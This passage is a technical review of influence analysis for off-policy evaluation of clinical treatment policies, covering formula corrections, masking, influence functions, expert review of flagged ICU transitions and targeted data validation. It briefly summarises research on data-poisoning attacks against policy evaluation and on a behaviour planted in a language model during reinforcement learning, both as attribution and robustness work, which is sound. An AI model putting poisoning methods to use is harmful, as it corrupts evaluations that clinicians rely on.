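In the simplest version, two transitions are neighbours if they have the same treatment and their starting states lie within a chosen distance of each other. The prediction for a state and treatment is an average over its neighbours. Two matrices hold the weights for these averages:

- $M_{ij}=1/N_i$ if transition $j$ is one of the $N_i$ neighbours of transition $i$, and 0 otherwise.
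- $M'_{ij}=1/N'_i$ if transition $j$ is one of the $N'_i$ neighbours of transition $i$'s next state, combined with the treatment that the policy would choose there, and 0 otherwise.

Write $\mathbf r$ for the list of recorded rewards, $\hat{\mathbf q}$ for the predictions at the start of each transition and $\hat{\mathbf q}'$ for the predictions at its next state under the policy. After enough passes,

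$$\hat{\mathbf q}'=M'(\mathbf r+\gamma\hat{\mathbf q}'),\qquad \hat{\mathbf q}=M(\mathbf r+\gamma\hat{\mathbf q}')=M\left(I+\gamma M'+\gamma^2M'^2+\dots\right)\mathbf r=\Phi\,\mathbf r$$

Each multiplication by $M'$ moves one step further into the future, and $\Phi_{ik}$ is the total weight of transition $k$'s reward in prediction $i$. The nearest-neighbour estimate is therefore also a weighted sum of recorded rewards, with weights on transitions instead of patients. In the example, the lone step's reward has a weight of 0.25, and the reward of each of the 20 has a weight of 0.0375.

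Let $u_j=r_j+\gamma\hat q'_j$, the quantity that transition $j$ contributes to any average that includes it. Removing $j$ changes prediction $i$ directly if $j$ is one of $i$'s neighbours, because the average loses a term. It also has an indirect effect through every transition $k$ whose predicted next step uses $j$. The change in $\hat q'_k$ has the same effect as a change in $k$'s reward, so $\Phi_{ik}$ passes it on to prediction $i$:

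$$I_{i,j}=\mathbb 1[j\text{ near }i]\,\frac{\hat q_i-u_j}{N_i-1}+\gamma\sum_{k}\Phi_{ik}\,\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\hat q'_k-u_j}{N'_k-1}& N'_k>1\\[2mm]-\hat q'_k & N'_k=1\end{cases}$$

For one of the five unrewarded steps in the example, the direct effect is zero because the step is not similar to any first step. It is a possible next step for three patients. For each of them, $\Delta_k$ is (0.75 − 0)/19, or 0.039, and $\Phi_{ik}$ is ¼. The three contributions add up to 0.030, as in the table.

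When $j$ is the only neighbour, the formula printed in the 2020 paper has $+\gamma\Phi_{ik}\hat q_j$ where the formula above has $-\gamma\Phi_{ik}\hat q'_k$. With the plus sign, deleting the lone step would raise the value from 0.8125 to 1.0625, which is above the highest return any patient can have. According to the sentence before the printed formula, the prediction drops to zero, so the missing minus sign is probably a misprint. Normalised influence ignores the sign of the total, but a wrong sign still matters when several effects of one transition are added together. Using $\hat q_j$ in place of $\hat q'_k$ makes little difference when the states are very close, but the prediction that disappears is $\hat q'_k$.

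A second problem affects the claim that the method is exact. The formula uses the $\Phi$ from the full data, which still includes the deleted transition. This matters only when a chain of predictions can use that transition more than once, as when a patient can return to a similar state and receive the same treatment again. Suppose the data contain two steps from the same state with the policy's treatment. One earns a reward of 1 and ends the stay, and the other earns nothing and leaves the patient in that state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the predicted value is 0.91. Deleting the rewarded step lowers the value to 0, but the formula gives a drop of only 0.17.

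Intensive-care patients often stay in much the same condition on the same dose for several steps, so such loops are likely unless the state includes the time since admission. Refitting without the flagged transitions would correct their influence estimates, but it would not reveal influential transitions that the formula had missed. A lower cut-off for the first screening would help catch those.

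### What the calculation costs

Gottesman and colleagues state that, for sparse matrices, the original evaluation takes time of order $N^2T$, where $T$ is the number of passes. Refitting for every transition would multiply this by $N$. With the formula, computing each influence takes roughly constant time, so the whole analysis takes time of order $N$ multiplied by the number of first steps, which is less than the evaluation takes.

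The paper's appendix also suggests a shortcut: skip any transition that is a possible next step for many others, on the grounds that its influence must be small. This is unsafe, because such a transition can have a large influence. Suppose 100 patients reach similar states where the policy would choose a dose that only one comparable patient received, and that patient's reward was 1. The estimate for all 100 depends on this one transition, and removing it lowers the value from 1 to 0. With a 5% cut-off, the shortcut would skip it, as it would any transition used by 20 or more others. Poor overlap produces this pattern, so reviewers especially need to see such transitions. Skipping also saves little computation, since the total work without it grows only with the number of neighbour links.

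### The linear method

Many analysts use a linear function instead of neighbours. Each state and treatment has a list of $D$ features, $\psi$, and the predicted future reward is $\psi^\top w$, where $w$ holds one coefficient per feature. Write $\psi_i$ for the features at the start of transition $i$ and $\psi'_i$ for the features of its next state with the policy's treatment. If the repeated regressions settle down, they settle at

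$$w=C^{-1}\sum_i\psi_i r_i,\qquad C=\sum_i\psi_i\left(\psi_i-\gamma\psi'_i\right)^\top$$

The published version defines the next-step features as multiplied by $\gamma$, then multiplies by $\gamma$ again in the solution. Code that followed both definitions would discount by $\gamma^2$ per step. With the AI Clinician's factor of 0.99, a patient who survives a full 18-step record would then contribute a return of about 71 instead of 84. This difference is larger than many of the improvements these studies report.

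Deleting transition $j$ subtracts $\psi_j\psi_j^\top$ from $C$ and adds back $\gamma\psi_j\psi_j'^\top$. Each is a rank-one change, the outer product of two vectors. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates a matrix's inverse after a rank-one change without inverting the matrix again. Gottesman and colleagues apply it twice to the stored $C^{-1}$, then recompute $w$ without the deleted reward. They report that this takes on the order of $D^3$ operations per transition, compared with $ND^2$ for the original fit.

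Both changes begin with the same vector, $\psi_j$, so one update is enough. The result then simplifies to

$$w_{-j}=w-\frac{C^{-1}\psi_j\,\delta_j}{1-h_j},\qquad \delta_j=r_j+\gamma\psi_j'^\top w-\psi_j^\top w,\qquad h_j=(\psi_j-\gamma\psi'_j)^\top C^{-1}\psi_j$$

This takes order $D^2$ operations per transition and is also easier to interpret. The number $\delta_j$ is the difference between what followed the transition and what the model predicted, and $h_j$ measures how much the fit depends on this transition. The transition's influence on any prediction is the change in $w$ multiplied by that prediction's features.

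The formula is undefined for the lone next step in the example. If each group of comparable steps has its own feature, only the lone step determines its group's coefficient. The model fits that step perfectly, so $\delta_j$ is 0, but $h_j$ is 1, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. (With a small penalty on large coefficients, removing the step would set its coefficient to zero and bring back the drop of 0.25.) A program that discarded undefined values would omit the most important transition from its list, so it should warn about any $h_j$ close to 1.

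With less specialised features, the linear model has the opposite weakness. Deleting one transition shifts the coefficients and so changes predictions for every patient, including those who have nothing in common with the patient it came from. The linear model also has no equivalent of running out of neighbours, so its output doesn't show when a prediction is an extrapolation.

### When two transitions hide each other

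Suppose the data in the example also contain an exact copy of the lone next step. The value is still 0.8125. Removing either copy changes nothing, because the other supplies the same prediction. Each therefore has a single-deletion influence of exactly zero, even though removing both lowers the value by 0.25, to 0.5625, as before.

Nearly identical transitions are common in patient records. Two consecutive steps from a stable patient on an unchanged dose may be almost the same, and one misrecorded measurement, carried forward, can affect both. Removing whole patients instead of single transitions removes both steps together and needs only one refit per patient, but it doesn't help when the similar transitions come from different patients. Testing every pair of transitions would cover that case, but 6,863 transitions make about 23.5 million pairs, which would take roughly 45 years at a minute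 per refit.

Statisticians call this effect masking. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, proved a version of it for regression with one variable and no intercept. If two similar points lie far enough from the rest, the effects of deleting each one separately add up to almost nothing, however much deleting both changes the slope. They also simulated 1,000 points with a falling trend and 10 distant ones. The fitted slope was +0.52 with all the points and −0.99 without the ten. Methods that scored points one at a time and added up the scores picked a mixture of distant and ordinary points to delete, and deleting them did not change the slope's sign.

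Masking also occurs in reinforcement learning. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated driving agent that stores its predictions in a table, so they could replay its training log exactly with chosen experiences left out. They looked for the smallest group of bad experiences behind each of 47 decisions. A single experience was enough for 25 decisions, and the other 22 needed a group.

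*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) estimates the largest change in a result that an analyst could cause by dropping a small share of the data, such as 1%. An exact search is impractical, since choosing 4 points out of 400 already allows more than a billion combinations. The approximation gives each data point an adjustable weight, calculates how fast the result changes as each weight falls slightly below 1, and adds up the largest effects. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the sample changed the sign of some estimated health effects.

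For a treatment policy, the equivalent would be the smallest set of transitions whose removal eliminates the estimated advantage over clinicians. Broderick and colleagues point out that one extra fit, without the suspected set, can show that the estimate is fragile. If the advantage disappears, the estimate is fragile, however rough the method that chose the set. If the advantage remains, the estimate may still be fragile, because the method may have chosen the wrong set. Fragility doesn't prove that the policy is useless. In their analysis, it arises whenever an effect is small compared with the noise in the data, even with a correct model and a large sample, and ordinary standard errors don't show it.

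Their approximation would miss the twins and even the lone step. Lowering the weight of the only item in an average doesn't change the average until the weight reaches zero, so the rate of change is zero. Huang and colleagues got their best results with a greedy method, which removes the most influential point, refits and repeats. It passed all their tests on linear regression, though they note that others have constructed cases where it fails. It would also fail on the twins. Allowed two removals, it would delete the first step that leads to the twins and then one of the 15 rewarded steps, ending at 0.74 when 0.56 was possible.

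For nearest-neighbour evaluation, the weights in $\Phi$ offer a simpler check. Each twin's reward has a weight of 0.125, more than three times the weight of any of the 20 steps in the well-supported state. A reviewer who sorts transitions by weight as well as by influence will find both twins near the top. For each state with, say, five or fewer comparable next steps, the analyst can also calculate how much the value estimate would change if all of them were removed. This change is the sole-neighbour term, $-\gamma\Phi_{ik}\hat q'_k$, and is the same 0.25 whether the state has one comparable step or two identical ones.

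### Influence depends on where zero is

Gottesman and colleagues use a simulated agent that walks across a plane towards a rewarding area to show which transitions become influential. They deleted most of the data in two regions and repeated the experiment 200 times. The remaining transitions in the region on the way to the reward had far more influence than transitions in a region with plenty of data, while those in the other region, which led to no reward, had almost none.

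That second result depends on the range of rewards, because the nearest-neighbour method predicts zero both when a stay has ended and when no comparable patient received the policy's treatment. If rewards run from 0 to 1, missing data therefore count as the worst possible outcome. In the intensive-care application, rewards run from −1 to 0, so missing data count as the best.

Suppose the researchers in the example code good and bad outcomes at the second step as 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The value becomes −0.1875. The lone next step now has a reward of 0, which is also the default used when it is deleted, so its influence falls from 31% to 0. The estimate in the denominator is also smaller in magnitude, so each of the 15 good outcomes in the well-supported state now has a normalised influence of 5.3%, and each of the five bad ones has 15.8%. With a 5% cut-off, a clinician would receive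 all 20 of these transitions, which hardly matter, and would not see the important lone transition.

With weighted importance sampling, recoding the reward distorts only the percentages. In fitted Q-evaluation it changes the influence itself, so reporting influence in deaths per hundred patients would not be enough. Instead of treating missing data as an outcome, the analyst can fill the gap once with the worst possible value and once with the best, and report both results. After the lone step is removed, the value lies between 0.5625 and 0.8125 on the original scale, and the width of that range is the same under either coding.

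The analyst can also change a transition's outcome instead of deleting the transition. Irfan and colleagues distinguish the two for their driving agent, which in one case preferred braking and steering left to driving straight on by a margin of 6.14. Deleting a single earlier experience of leaving the road changed the margin to −1.49, reversing the preference. Keeping the experience but cancelling its penalty reduced the margin to 0.48. For a value estimate, the analyst can similarly compute how much the estimate would change if this patient had died instead of surviving. In the nearest-neighbour method, this is the transition's weight multiplied by the change in reward, which is 0.25 for the lone step under both codings and 0.125 for each twin.

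### Neural networks

When the value function is a neural network, there is no formula for the fit without one transition. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an approximation from robust statistics to models of this kind. It estimates what would happen if a training example counted very slightly less, then scales that up to a full deletion:

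$$I_j\approx\nabla\hat v^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j$$

Here $\nabla\ell_j$ is the direction in which example $j$'s error changes the network's parameters, $H$ is the curvature of the total training error, and $\nabla\hat v$ converts a change in the parameters into a change in the output. Koh and Liang found the results useful even for networks that break the theory's assumptions.

In a linear model, the same approximation omits the division by $1-h_j$, so it understates the effect of transitions with an $h_j$ near 1, which have few others like them. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compares it with a single Newton step, which also updates the curvature for the deleted data and is exact for ordinary least squares. The paper analyses logistic regression with normally distributed features and a very large sample. Its results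 imply that, for one deletion, the influence function's error is larger than the Newton step's by a factor of about the square root of the number of parameters, or about ten for a model with 100. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds second-order terms for groups, because removing a group can move the parameters too far for a first-order estimate.

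With neural networks, training also rarely reaches the minimum that the theory assumes, and retraining on the same data with a different random seed gives a different network. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) review both problems in *Under the Influence* and test influence functions on language models. They trained models with and without the examples that teach a particular grammatical rule or fact, then checked whether influence functions could find those examples. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but often did not contain the rule or fact itself.

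The most accurate approximation, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), fixes the seed and the order of the data, then differentiates through the whole training run to get the exact rate of change for one particular network. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data and compared the predicted effects with the effects of retraining. The rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97. The method requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, so analysts may have to modify their training procedure.

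This method suits a value estimate fairly well because the computation grows with the number of outputs to explain, and total influence concerns only one. A reviewer who wanted individual influences for hundreds of patients would need a method that takes less computation, such as the approximation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), though its accuracy falls as the number of outputs grows if the amount of computation is fixed. Random 1% subsets consist mostly of ordinary examples, so a high score on that test doesn't guarantee that the method will correctly measure the influence of a transition with no neighbours, where the rate of change can be a poor guide to the effect of deletion.

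Influence estimates have so far been much less accurate in reinforcement learning. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that collect new data as they learn. On two simulated walking tasks, its estimates had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the effects of removing data and retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method that compares gradients. Still, discarding the experiences estimated to be harmful let the agents reach the same performance with 43% fewer rounds of data collection on average, so a weak ranking can be good enough for filtering training data. It is much less suitable as a basis for telling a clinician that one hour in a patient's chart accounts for 29% of an estimate.

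*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that when a learner shapes its own future data, removing an experience can mean two different things, depending on whether the later data change as well. This ambiguity doesn't arise with hospital records, which are fixed before the evaluation starts. However, fitted Q-evaluation trains each regression on the predictions of the one before, so errors in an approximate influence can build up over the passes. The scores for image classifiers and walking robots are therefore only a rough guide to how well these methods would do on a neural value function for sepsis.

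Much of the other recent work on fixed datasets explains something other than a policy's estimated value. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath et al., 2025) traces an agent's decisions to segments of recorded behaviour, which helps to explain why a policy recommends a dose but not why its estimated value is high. *CUPID* (2025) measures the influence of single demonstrations on a robot's performance, but its formula averages over runs of the trained policy, which researchers can't collect from patients as they can from a robot. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) comes closest to this problem. It uses influence functions to find damaging changes to the data behind five evaluation methods, in medical and control tasks, and finds the estimates highly vulnerable.

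Anyone who applies an approximate method to patient data should also compare it with a trivial baseline. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a language model during reinforcement learning and tried to recover the training steps responsible. Ranking steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method on two of three random seeds. For a value estimate, a comparable baseline would be to rank transitions by how few neighbours they have.

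With a few hundred patients and a small network, direct refitting may be the better choice. An analyst can leave out one patient at a time, keeping the seed fixed, and then repeat this with several seeds. If changing the seed moves the estimate more than removing a patient does, that patient's influence is too uncertain to justify a clinician's review.

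## Showing influential transitions to an intensivist

A transition can be influential because a monitor gave a false reading or because the patient really did respond unusually, and the influence calculation doesn't show which. Gottesman and colleagues (2020) therefore propose asking an expert, with rules for which transitions the expert should see and what to do with the answers. They illustrated the rules on simulated cancer patients, then tried them on intensive-care records with one intensivist, a doctor who specialises in intensive care.

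### What to do with a flagged transition

The analyst chooses a threshold for normalised influence, which was 5% in both experiments. If no transition exceeds it, the estimate counts as stable, though Gottesman and colleagues add that it could still fail in many other ways.

If some transitions exceed the threshold, the expert judges whether each is representative, meaning that a patient in that state who got that treatment would likely reach the recorded next state. If the expert accepts all of them, the analyst can have some confidence in the estimate. If the expert rejects one, the analyst can distrust the whole estimate, remove the transition and recompute, or narrow the claim to patients whose predictions don't depend on it. Individual influences identify these patients, but there may be few. In the four-patient example from the previous section, removing the lone next step changed all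 four predictions, so the narrowed claim would cover no patients.

The analyst can reject some estimates without an expert. An influential transition may lead to a state where no comparable patient received the treatment that the policy would choose next. The estimate then depends on a course of treatment that is not in the data, and Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the policy cannot be evaluated from these data. Clinicians can still use such a transition to work out what further data the researchers need. The analyst can reject estimates this way only when the estimation method is based on neighbours.

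Influential transitions often occur consecutively. Suppose the only route from a common starting state to a good outcome passes through four consecutive steps of one patient's stay. If the reward comes at the end, deleting any of the four breaks the route and loses the whole reward, so all four have the same influence and the expert needs to see only one. Showing only one is less exact when every step has its own reward, as in the intensive-care study, because the steps then differ in influence. If each of the four steps carries a penalty, deleting the second removes three penalties from the prediction, while deleting the fourth removes one. The step shown may also not be the faulty one, so the expert needs to see the hours around it.

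A harder problem is that the expert judges what usually happens, but real events can be unusual. If a treatment kills one patient in 50 and the data contain one such death, an expert could reasonably call the death atypical, but removing it would make the treatment look safe. Broderick and colleagues found that trimming outliers from a cash-transfer trial did not necessarily make its results less sensitive to a few data points. They advise researchers to keep a fragile result but treat it as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, which is closer to narrowing the claim than to removing the case.

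Removing cases also undermines the confidence interval. In *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal*, Chen and Bien (2017) studied what happens when analysts delete outliers from a linear regression and then compute an interval as if the remaining points were the original data. In simulations with 19 ordinary points and one outlier, the usual 95% interval was accurate when the outlier was obvious but missed the true value too often when the outlier was less obvious. Their correction works for formal deletion rules, such as a cut-off on a standard influence measure. They warn that the distribution needed for a correction may be impossible to obtain when a person decides by looking at plots, as an expert reviewer does.

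### Four simulated cancer datasets

The cancer simulator uses four variables to describe the growth of a patient's tumour, and each step represents a month. The evaluation policy gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops it until month 30. The simulated clinicians follow the same policy, except that they choose at random 30% of the time. Because researchers can run the policy in the simulator, they know its true value and can calculate the error of each estimate.

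| Simulated data | Value error | What the method flagged | Response under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many patients, predictable responses | Under 1% | Nothing | Treat the estimate as stable |
| Fewer patients, predictable responses | 38% | A sequence ending where no comparable data exist | Declare that the data cannot evaluate the policy |
| Somewhat random responses | 8% | Several transitions on the expected course | An expert would accept them |
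| More random responses, with extreme outliers | 23% | Transitions that start near the expected course and then leave it | An expert would reject them |

The rules give a sensible answer in all four cases, but no expert reviewed the simulated patients. Gottesman and colleagues infer what a clinician would decide by comparing the flagged transitions with the average course under the policy, which the simulator supplies. A clinician looking at hospital records would have to rely on experience alone. Four examples also can't show how often the rules pass a bad estimate or reject a good one. To measure that, researchers would need to repeat the exercise on many simulated datasets and have clinicians review the flagged transitions without seeing the average course.

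The 8% error in the case an expert would accept is large compared with some claimed improvements. For example, the sepsis policy that chose among the three most common treatments had an estimated value about 5% above the clinicians'. The error would partly cancel if it affected both values, but an expert's approval of the flagged transitions would not show whether it did.

### Low blood pressure in intensive care

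For the real data, Gottesman and colleagues chose the treatment of hypotension (abnormally low blood pressure). They used MIMIC-III records of adults whose stay in a medical intensive-care unit lasted at least a day and included at least seven readings of 65 mmHg or lower for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat. They kept up to the first 48 hours of each stay. Of the 1,733 eligible stays, they used 346 to learn the policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. They left out the remaining 1,041 to save computation, although more data would have given many transitions more neighbours and so less influence.

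The state has 29 variables: 11 measurements, 8 indicators of whether staff had taken certain measurements, and 10 summaries of earlier treatment. The 16 actions combine four levels of fluid with four of vasopressor. The reward depends on the next blood pressure. It is −1 at 40 mmHg, the lowest value in the data, and rises to −0.15 at 55, −0.05 at 60 and 0 at 65 or above. If the patient produces at least 30 mL of urine an hour, any pressure of 55 or higher also earns 0, because a slightly low pressure matters less when the kidneys are working. Rewards are not discounted.

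The evaluation policy recommends the most common action among the 50 most similar states in the training data, so in effect it recommends what a clinician's colleagues usually do. A policy this close to practice should have better overlap than most learned policies, yet six transitions still exceeded the 5% threshold.

For each of the six influential transitions, the intensivist saw aligned plots covering the flagged step and the time around it. Two plots showed the treatments, first as the actual doses and then as the levels used in the analysis. The others showed mean arterial pressure, urine output and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for level of consciousness, with abnormal ranges shaded red. Gottesman and colleagues report the intensivist's verdict on two of the transitions.

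One influential transition was a sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody treated. Its influence was 29% of the value estimate. Before and after the drop, the patient had a stable pressure, was alert and produced a normal amount of urine. The intensivist concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief episode of no clinical importance. The researchers replaced the reading with the patient's last normal pressure, 80 mmHg, and repeated the evaluation and the influence analysis. The transition's influence no longer exceeded the threshold.

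In the other case, the patient's consciousness score fell suddenly and the blood pressure worsened, but the record showed no treatment until the next step. The intensivist attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this transition also fell below the threshold.

The remaining four transitions, two of them from the same stay, appear in the paper's appendix without a verdict.

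### How data preparation can amplify a false reading

The way the data were prepared probably made the low blood pressure reading more influential. For most variables, the state contains the latest measurement, but for blood pressure it contains the lowest value since the previous decision. A single falsely low reading therefore represents the whole interval, which can last up to four hours.

A false reading can even add a decision that no clinician made. The researchers started a new step whenever a clinician began, changed or stopped a treatment. They also added a step at any pressure below 60 mmHg if there was no other decision within an hour, assuming that a clinician had seen the low pressure and chosen not to treat it. An isolated false reading would therefore appear in the data as a clinician choosing not to treat severe hypotension, which is what the flagged transition looks like.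 If that happened here, changing the reading to 80 and repeating only the evaluation would leave the false decision in the data.

It may be more useful to change how the data are prepared, for example by requiring two low readings in a row before adding a decision. This would deal with similar errors in every stay, including those no one reviewed. Such errors are probably common, since *Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals* (2025), a review of 73 articles, describes false readings as a pervasive problem.

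### Why a flag disappears

Both corrected transitions fell below the threshold, but this is weak evidence that the corrections were right. With the nearest-neighbour method, a transition's influence depends largely on how far its outcome lies from those of its neighbours. Replacing an unusual reading with an ordinary one reduces that distance whether or not the unusual reading was accurate. If the patient's pressure had truly collapsed, changing the reading to 80 would probably have removed the flag too.

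The right fix also depends on which of the intensivist's two explanations for the low reading is correct. If the monitor was wrong, the researchers should correct the reading. If the pressure did fall briefly, they should keep the reading and change the reward, which penalises an episode of no clinical importance.

The mistimed fluids are harder to judge. Staff often chart an observation under the start of the hour, according to *Time types*, a page of MIMIC's documentation, so one made at 04:23 can appear at 04:00. A consciousness score taken at 04:50 could then appear 50 minutes before fluids given at the same moment. In that case, the score's time should be corrected, not the fluids'. Hourly charting would not explain the worsening blood pressure, though, because continuously monitored vital signs usually carry their exact time, according to the MIMIC documentation.

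Alternatively, the team may really have responded late. Moving the fluids earlier would then attribute the patient's later condition to timely treatment that the patient never received. In *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* (2026), nurses described entering times before they gave the care. The intensivist inferred the opposite error, that the fluids went in earlier than the record shows. Charting habits at MIMIC's hospital may have differed, but knowing in general that time stamps are unreliable is not enough to decide which one to change, or in which direction.

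A reviewer could settle some of these questions with evidence from outside the dataset, such as the nursing notes or the monitor's original trace. The intensivist judged by what looked plausible in plots of the recorded data, which can be a poor way to identify false readings. In *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine*, labels added afterwards included only 14% of the artefacts that observers had noted live.

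The review also depended on a single intensivist, although the paper's introduction refers to practising clinicians. The intensivist belonged to the research team and had advised on data preparation and on how to measure similarity between patients. Involving a team member is a sensible way to develop a method, but it leaves open whether an independent clinician would have reached the same conclusions.

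Gottesman and colleagues do not report the estimate before or after the corrections, so a reader can't see how far the corrections moved it. Even they could not have checked whether it moved towards the truth, because nobody knows the policy's true value. They state in the abstract that the method can identify limitations in an evaluation and make it more robust. The study supports the first claim, because the review found two suspicious records that a confidence interval would not have revealed. It supports the second only in the sense that the estimate came to depend less on those two records.

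An estimate can also be stable but wrong. Unmeasured confounding, for example, can spread an error over hundreds of transitions without any one of them having an influence above 5%. Similar transitions can hide each other's influence, as the previous section showed. Gottesman and colleagues accept that expert review complements error bounds but does not replace them.

### When missing data count as normal blood pressure

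Another problem is that the nearest-neighbour method defaults to zero when data are missing, and zero is the best possible reward in this study. A patient whose course runs out of comparable data therefore counts as having no low blood pressure from then on. This is an inference from the formulas and the reward, and Gottesman and colleagues do not discuss it.

Suppose a patient's pressure stays at 60 mmHg, with too little urine to cancel the penalty. Over 18 steps, the median length of a stay in this study, the total reward would be −0.9. If the comparable data run out after six steps, the method predicts −0.3 because it counts the missing rewards as zero. A policy could therefore raise its estimated value by recommending treatments that clinicians rarely gave. If the missing rewards were instead set to the worst possible value, the prediction would be −12.3. That would require a pressure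 of 40 mmHg for 12 consecutive steps, which is not realistic, but it shows that the prediction depends heavily on the value used for missing rewards.

The rule about dead ends might not catch this, because it applies only to influential transitions. As in the recoded example in the previous section, a lone next step has no influence if it earns no penalty and then leads to a dead end. Lone transitions with bad outcomes are flagged, because deleting them removes a penalty. The expert would then see the records that make the policy look bad but miss some of the gaps that make it look good.

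The analyst can find those gaps by counting how often the policy's next treatment has no neighbours, whether or not the transition is influential, and can show a clinician what kinds of patient are involved.

### Repairing only the influential records

Even if the expert is right about every flagged case, correcting only those cases can make the estimate worse. Suppose that of 40 comparable final steps, four have a recorded reward of −1 for very low pressure and 36 have a reward of 0, so the estimate is −0.10. If one of the four low readings is false, and one of the other 36 patients had a very low pressure that nobody recorded, the two errors cancel and −0.10 is correct. Correcting only the false reading would then make the estimate less accurate.

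Deleting one of the four penalised steps changes the estimate by 23%, while deleting any other step changes it by 2.6%. With a 5% threshold, the expert sees only those four steps, correctly identifies the false reading and has it changed to 0. The estimate becomes −0.075, which makes the policy look a quarter better than it is. The corrected step now has an influence of 2.6%, so the analysis no longer flags it.

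This matters because records below the threshold can contain many errors. In *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (2026), the administration records for continuous drug infusions matched bedside recordings only 31% of the time on average. Most of the errors were missing entries. For norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor in the hypotension study, the median error rate was 100%. Records from a pediatric ICU at another hospital may differ a good deal from those in MIMIC-III, but the six flagged transitions are unlikely to be the only ones with errors.

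*ActiveClean* (Krishnan, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes the same danger in regression. In its example, an error shifts many of the points sideways. If only two of them are repaired, a line fitted to the mix of repaired and unrepaired points slopes in the opposite direction to the true one, which is worse than repairing nothing. Fitting only the clean points can be just as misleading when there are few of them.

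Their method still targets repairs. It samples records with known probabilities, favouring those most likely to matter, and uses these probabilities when it updates the model. On a database of payments to doctors, a model for detecting disallowed payments found 66% of them with the original data and 97% after full cleaning. With targeted cleaning, it reached 80% after repairing less than 1.6% of the records.

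Statisticians who work with hospital databases use a similar approach called two-phase sampling, in which they have the error-prone records for everyone and check a chosen subset against the source documents. Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters*, use influence to decide how many records to check. They divide patients into groups and check more from groups that are large or whose influence varies widely. For a total sample of $n$, the number to check in group $k$ is

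$$n_k=n\,\frac{N_k\sigma_k}{\sum_{l}N_l\sigma_l}$$

where $N_k$ is the size of the group and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of influence within it. Each checked record then stands for $N_k/n_k$ records from its group. The groups with little influence still get some checks, so errors there can enter the estimate.

In the example with 40 steps, the expert could check all four penalised steps and a random 12 of the other 36, counting each correction among the 12 three times. The 12 have a one-in-three chance of including the missed low pressure. If they do, the estimate is −0.15, and otherwise it is −0.075. The average over all possible samples is the correct value, −0.10, but any single review could be well off. Checking more records would reduce that variation.

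For the hypotension study, the intensivist would review a random sample of the 6,857 transitions below the threshold as well as the six above it. If the intensivist checked 200 of the unflagged transitions and found errors in ten, about 340 of the 6,857 would probably contain errors. The analyst could use the weighted corrections to estimate how much the value would change if all the errors were corrected. The estimate would be approximate, because correcting one transition also changes the predictions for others, and the theory that Yang and colleagues use covers regression coefficients, not policy values.

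Checking only extreme cases can be enough if analysts model the errors in the rest. *Two-phase validation sampling via principal components to improve efficiency in multi-model estimation* (Lotspeich and Manschot, 2025) selects patients with the highest and lowest values of a summary score. It uses their checked records to learn how recorded and true values are related, then fills in plausible true values for everyone else. The selection must depend only on information available for all patients, which is true of influence scores computed from the original records. The method would also need the influential cases to have the same kinds of errors as the others, which is doubtful if an artefact made them influential.

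The work need not be prohibitive. In *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling*, auditors checked the data of 100 patients in three waves by looking up the recorded values in the hospital's own system. The researchers used the early waves to choose later patients and improve the instructions. A similar audit of a treatment policy's data would let the intensivist compare a suspicious blood pressure with its source before anyone changed it to 80.

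## Comparing a model's simulated patients with the medical record

When a value estimate comes from simulated patients, the model that generates them can be wrong even if every medical record is accurate. Correcting individual records, as the researchers did in the hypotension study, would not fix the model's errors, but a clinician can look for them by comparing simulated patients with real ones.

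In the AI Clinician's setting, the transition model is a table of proportions:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times patients in state $s$ received treatment $a$, and $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times they were in state $s'$ four hours later. Each roll-out draws its next states with these probabilities until the simulated patient leaves or dies.

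Ranking data points by influence is a poor way to find errors in this table. A data preparation rule can distort thousands of transitions, but deleting any one of them changes almost nothing. The ranking can also miss a treatment with a few lucky outcomes. If all six recorded patients who received it survived, deleting one still leaves a survival rate of 100%.

### Why model-based values tend to be too high

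The sepsis analysis by Gottesman and colleagues (2018) shows how large the error can be. Their model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, but even a policy that prevented every death would have a value of only about 50. The value of the clinicians' care was 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or about 30, since 21% of patients died and the average stay was 13 steps.

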